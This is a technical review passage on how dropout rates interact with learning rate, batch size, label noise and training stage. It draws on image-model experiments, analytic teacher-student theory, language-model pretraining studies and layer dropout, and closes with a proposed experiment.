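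To test this in a real model, they took a language model partway through training and increased its batch size 16-fold, raising the learning rate by the square-root rule. This gave a higher loss than continuing with the small batch. They then made the same change but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. That removed between 35 and 59.5 per cent of the extra loss over the next 8 per cent of training, depending on when they made the switch. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3 per cent. For switches made near the end of training, after the learning rate had decayed, keeping small-batch updates in either set of directions made no significant difference.

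## Which dropout rates improve held-out performance

Dropout helps networks that pass over a limited data set many times, but it has mostly hurt language models that see each token once. Noise from small batches follows a similar pattern. The best dropout rate also depends on the number of units, the amount of label noise, and the stage of training.

### Gains on small data sets

In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues tested dropout on image, speech, text and genetic data, and it improved held-out performance on every data set. On CIFAR-100, a convolutional network misclassified 43.5 per cent of the test images without dropout and 37.2 per cent with dropout in every layer. The gain was much smaller on newswire articles sorted into 50 topics, where the error fell from 31.1 to 29.6 per cent.

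Srivastava and colleagues recommended dropout rates between 0.2 and 0.5 for hidden units. In a sweep on MNIST digits, using three hidden layers of 2,048 units, the test error was nearly flat between rates of 0.2 and 0.6. It was higher with almost no dropout and at very high rates, where the network could no longer fit its training data. At a rate of 0.9 the test error was 2.7 per cent, but it fell to 1.7 per cent when they enlarged the layers to keep the expected number of active units constant. Much of the harm therefore came from having too few units left. They suggest dividing the usual layer size by 1−q, where q is the dropout rate, which turns 1,000 units into 2,000 at q = 0.5.

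They also varied the amount of data from 100 to 50,000 digits without changing the dropout rate. With 100 or 500 digits, dropout gave no improvement, because the network could memorise the images despite the noise. With more data, the gain grew and then shrank. The dropout penalty may explain part of the decline. It is added to the average loss, so it stays equally strong as the data set grows, although a larger data set needs less regularisation.

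*Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting* recommends 10 to 100 times the learning rate that suits a network without dropout, and a momentum of 0.95 to 0.99 instead of 0.9, because the mask noise makes many gradients cancel. This advice seems to contradict the idea that dropout is a source of heat. A tenfold learning rate and a momentum of 0.99 would together raise the temperature a hundredfold, before counting any noise from the masks.

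Part of that increase is a matter of convention. In their version of dropout, the kept outputs are not scaled up during training, and the weights are multiplied by 1−q afterwards. For plain SGD, a learning rate of η in this version moves the weights that follow a dropout layer as much as (1−q)²η does in the modern version. At q = 0.5, the first factor of four in the increase therefore only restores the original step size. Srivastava and colleagues also capped the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, which kept the weights from blowing up when steps were large. On MNIST, the error was 1.35 per cent with the cap alone, 1.25 with dropout and an ordinary weight penalty, and 1.05 with dropout and the cap.

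### Label noise and extra units

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, worked out the best dropout rate in a model they could solve. A fixed "teacher" network with M hidden units labels random inputs, and noise of variance σ² corrupts the labels. A "student" network with K hidden units trains on one new example per step. When the inputs have many components, a few differential equations describe the whole of training. These equations closely matched a simulation with 50,000 input components.

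Each student unit learns a signal that points towards the teacher's weights and a stray component that comes from the noise. Without dropout, all the units train on the same examples and acquire similar stray components, which add up in the network's output. Dropout trains the units partly on different examples, so their stray components are less alike and partly cancel. But each unit also gets fewer updates and learns less of the signal. With K = 2, M = 1, η = 1 and σ = 0.3, a dropout rate of 0.32 gave a clearly lower held-out error than no dropout.

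Early in training, if the student's weights start at zero, the change in held-out error is proportional to

η(M/3 + σ²)·(r³ + (K−1)r⁴) − M·r²,

where r = 1−q is the share of units that each step keeps. The last term is the benefit from the signal. The r³ term is the harm from each unit's own stray component, and the r⁴ term is the harm from the similarity between units. M/3 is the variance of the teacher's output, so M/3 + σ² is the total variance of the labels. (The paper prints the factor K−1 on the wrong term, but its formula for the best rate agrees with the version here.) The table shows the dropout rates that minimise this expression for M = 1.

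| Student units K | Learning rate η | Best q, no label noise | Best q, σ² = 0.09 | Best q, σ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

The best dropout rate rises with the label noise and the number of student units. It also rises with the learning rate η, because η and the variance of the labels appear only as a product. That product resembles a temperature for a batch size of one. In this model, dropout counteracts the harm from gradient noise, so training at a higher temperature needs more dropout.

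Lowering the learning rate would repair the damage better than dropout. When Mori and Mignacco minimised the early error over both the learning rate and the dropout rate, the best dropout rate was zero, with a learning rate of M/(2K(M/3 + σ²)). For K = 2, M = 1 and σ² = 0.09, that is 0.59. With two student units and a retuned learning rate, a dropout rate of 0.5 makes the early improvement a third smaller. Their model doesn't scale up the kept outputs during training, so early on dropout acts like multiplying the learning rate by (1−q)². In the modern version, which does scale them up, the same formula implies that dropout only adds noise at this stage.

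Later in training, the error reaches a plateau where every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. Dropout can help a little here even with a tiny learning rate. For students with very many units, the best rate is 1/12, or about 0.08. For K = 2 and M = 1, it is approximately

0.069 + η(6.4σ² − 0.02).

With σ² = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 thus raises the best dropout rate from 0.07 to 0.13.

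If training continues, each student unit may specialise in one teacher unit, which lowers the error further. Too much dropout prevents this. Mori and Mignacco studied a student with K = 2 at a learning rate of 0.1. With little label noise (σ = 0.1), it did best with little or no dropout at every stage of training. With much more noise (σ = 1), a dropout rate of 0.3 was better than 0.04, although the student specialised only at 0.04. At intermediate noise, higher dropout rates were better for short runs and lower rates for long runs.

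### Dropout that changes during training

Since the best rate depends on the stage of training, a schedule can do better than a constant rate. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, used control theory to find the schedule with the lowest final error in the same kind of model. The best schedule starts without dropout and raises the rate gradually. At first the units learn the signal quickly, so it is better to train all of them at every step. Once this learning slows, keeping their stray components different becomes more useful. With noisier labels, dropout should begin sooner and increase faster.

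Applying dropout late in training is the reverse of annealing, where the noise is strongest at the start. Mignacco and Mori did find a form of annealing when they applied the same method to the batch size. They studied a network that learns to remove noise from its inputs, and averaged each update over several noisy copies of an example. The best schedule increased the number of copies during training, which cools the run. The two results suggest that dropout helps late in training because it makes units less alike, which cooling doesn't do.

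The theory covers two-layer networks that see every example once, at a constant learning rate. It therefore can't show how dropout affects memorisation when a network sees the same data repeatedly, and dropout was originally used to reduce that memorisation.

### Language models that see each token once

Early language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout helps when a model passes over its text only once. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They tested dropout rates including 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

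The models without dropout had the lowest held-out loss. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The BERT model without dropout scored higher on question answering after further training, and marginally higher on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a separate comparison with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three random seeds, no dropout worked best, followed by a rate of 0.15 and then 0.3.

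Zhuang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that dropout early in training could reduce underfitting. Liu, Bauer and Manning tested this by applying dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training. The resulting models were also worse than those trained without dropout.

The result agrees with the finding that minibatch noise doesn't help in online training. It is also compatible with the solvable model, where dropout can help a student that sees each example once. That student trains at a constant learning rate, whereas the language models' learning rate fell during training, which removes some of the fitted noise without dropout. The experiments used the same learning rate schedule at every dropout rate, so retuning it might narrow the gap. This seems unlikely to reverse the ranking, because the loss rose steadily with the dropout rate.

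Developers increasingly repeat their training text, which could make dropout useful again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how repetition affects the loss and found that a second pass over the text was worth nearly as much as new text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it had 300. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for repeated text.

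Chai and Xiong tested a different kind of randomness, splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. It helped only when the training data was repeated many times. If dropout on units behaves the same way, its best rate would stay near zero for the first few passes and then rise. That prediction matches the gains on small image data sets and the losses in single-pass training, but they didn't test dropout on units.

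### Skipping whole layers

Layer dropout skips entire blocks of a network at random. In a transformer, each block adds a correction to its input, so the network still works when a block is missing. Skipping a block also saves its computation, while ordinary dropout usually computes all the outputs and then zeroes some of them.

*Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) tested layer dropout in more than 2,400 training runs, on language models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The models trained on each token once, with 20 tokens per parameter in most experiments. In the best configuration, the dropout rate rose linearly from zero in the first block to a maximum in the last, and all the rates fell linearly to zero over training. The table compares schedules for a 906-million-parameter model, whose validation loss without dropout was 1.953.

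| Dropout over the course of training | Loss with 5% of computation saved | 10% saved | 20% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.961 | 1.972 | 1.998 |
| Rising from zero | 1.979 | 2.014 | 2.090 |
| Falling to zero | 1.951 | 1.955 | 1.983 |

A falling dropout rate worked best at every level of savings, but it beat the model without dropout only once in this table, by 0.002. With 1.8 billion parameters, layer dropout lowered the loss from 1.849 to 1.836 and saved 15 per cent of the computation. With 3.9 billion parameters, it saved 20 per cent but raised the loss from 1.732 to 1.745. In the largest model, it saved 25 per cent and the loss was 1.663, but Elhoushi and colleagues report no run of that size without dropout for comparison.

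In these results, the main advantage of layer dropout is that each update takes less computation. At an equal number of updates, it usually gave a similar or slightly higher loss. It also made models less sensitive to missing blocks. When every other block was skipped after training, the 3.9-billion-parameter model trained with layer dropout had a loss of 2.13, compared with 6.45 for the one trained without it.

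Lowering the dropout rate during training resembles annealing, and Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that the early noise may help the model explore. Their other explanation is that the model effectively grows during training. Their 3.9-billion-parameter model used 60 per cent of its blocks on average at the start and all of them by the end. A network that gradually deepens might train efficiently even if the skipped blocks weren't chosen at random, so the schedule's benefit isn't evidence that dropout sets a temperature.

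Two other results are evidence against layer dropout helping by heating training. Elhoushi and colleagues compared drawing a separate mask for each text sequence with sharing one mask across the whole batch. Both methods have the same penalty, but a shared mask leaves more noise. Separate masks gave a lower loss at every dropout rate, so the extra noise was harmful. In the 271-million-parameter model, the best learning rate, batch size and weight decay stayed about the same at most dropout rates. If the masks had heated training substantially, the best learning rate should have been lower or the best batch size larger to compensate. At very high dropout rates the best learning rate and weight decay did fall, so heating may matter there.

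That stability depended on multiplying the output of each kept block by 1/(1−q). Without this scaling, the size of the network's internal signals changed with the dropout rate, and Elhoushi and colleagues concluded that each rate would need its own tuning. Researchers who omit the scaling can therefore mistake a change in signal size for an exchange between dropout and learning rate.

### Trading dropout against other noise

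Leslie Smith advised in 2018 balancing the total amount of regularisation by using weaker weight decay and dropout when the learning rate is high, because a high learning rate already regularises a network. In the solvable model, the best dropout rate instead rises with the learning rate. Both can be right in different settings. When a network trains repeatedly on a small data set, gradient noise can prevent overfitting, and dropout may then be redundant. In the solvable model, gradient noise makes the student fit the label noise, and dropout reduces this effect.

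Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, varied the dropout rate together with the learning rate and batch size. They trained a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST until it classified 99 per cent of its training images correctly. Dropout rates up to 0.2 slightly improved test accuracy with both a small and a larger batch. At higher rates, sharpness measured without dropout kept falling, but accuracy eventually fell too. For example, with a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, a dropout rate of 0.7 gave a flatter but less accurate network than a rate of 0.1.

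Kaur and colleagues found that the same range of dropout rates was useful at both batch sizes. This is weak evidence against the idea that dropout simply replaces minibatch noise, since the network trained with small batches should then have needed less dropout. The gains were small and each setting had three runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest shift in the best rate. They also suspected that dropout and small batches lower sharpness by a similar mechanism, but even if they do, their effects on accuracy may differ.

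None of these experiments directly tests whether a higher dropout rate can replace a higher η/B. A direct test would combine several dropout rates with several batch sizes. The table gives an example with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, which keeps the curvature limit 2/η constant. The example assumes that the data contribute a gradient variance of 1 and that, at q = 0.5, the masks contribute another 1, as in the apartment model. In a real network, the experimenter would have to measure both variances.

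| Run | Dropout rate q | Batch size B | Masks per example | Temperature T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 32 | – | 0.0016 |
| B | 0 | 16 | – | 0.0031 |
| C | 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 0.0031 |
| D | 0.5 | 64 | 1 | 0.0016 |
| E | 0.5 | 32 | many | 0.0016 |

If temperature were all that mattered, B would match C on held-out data, and A, D and E would match one another. If C, D and E all did better than A and B, the benefit would come from the penalty. Comparing D with E would test whether mask noise can replace minibatch noise, because the two runs have the same penalty and temperature but different sources of noise.

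All runs should have the same number of updates, as in the batch-size experiments of Smith, Elsen and De, and that number should be large enough that the extra epochs at larger batch sizes no longer matter. Even then, one set of five runs would not be enough, because the best temperature could differ between dropout rates. The full experiment would search for the best η/B at each dropout rate with several random seeds, using one set of data to choose the settings and another to report the results. If dropout can replace minibatch noise, the best η/B should fall as the dropout rate rises, while the best accuracy stays the same. If the best accuracy also rises, dropout adds something that a higher η/B can't provide.
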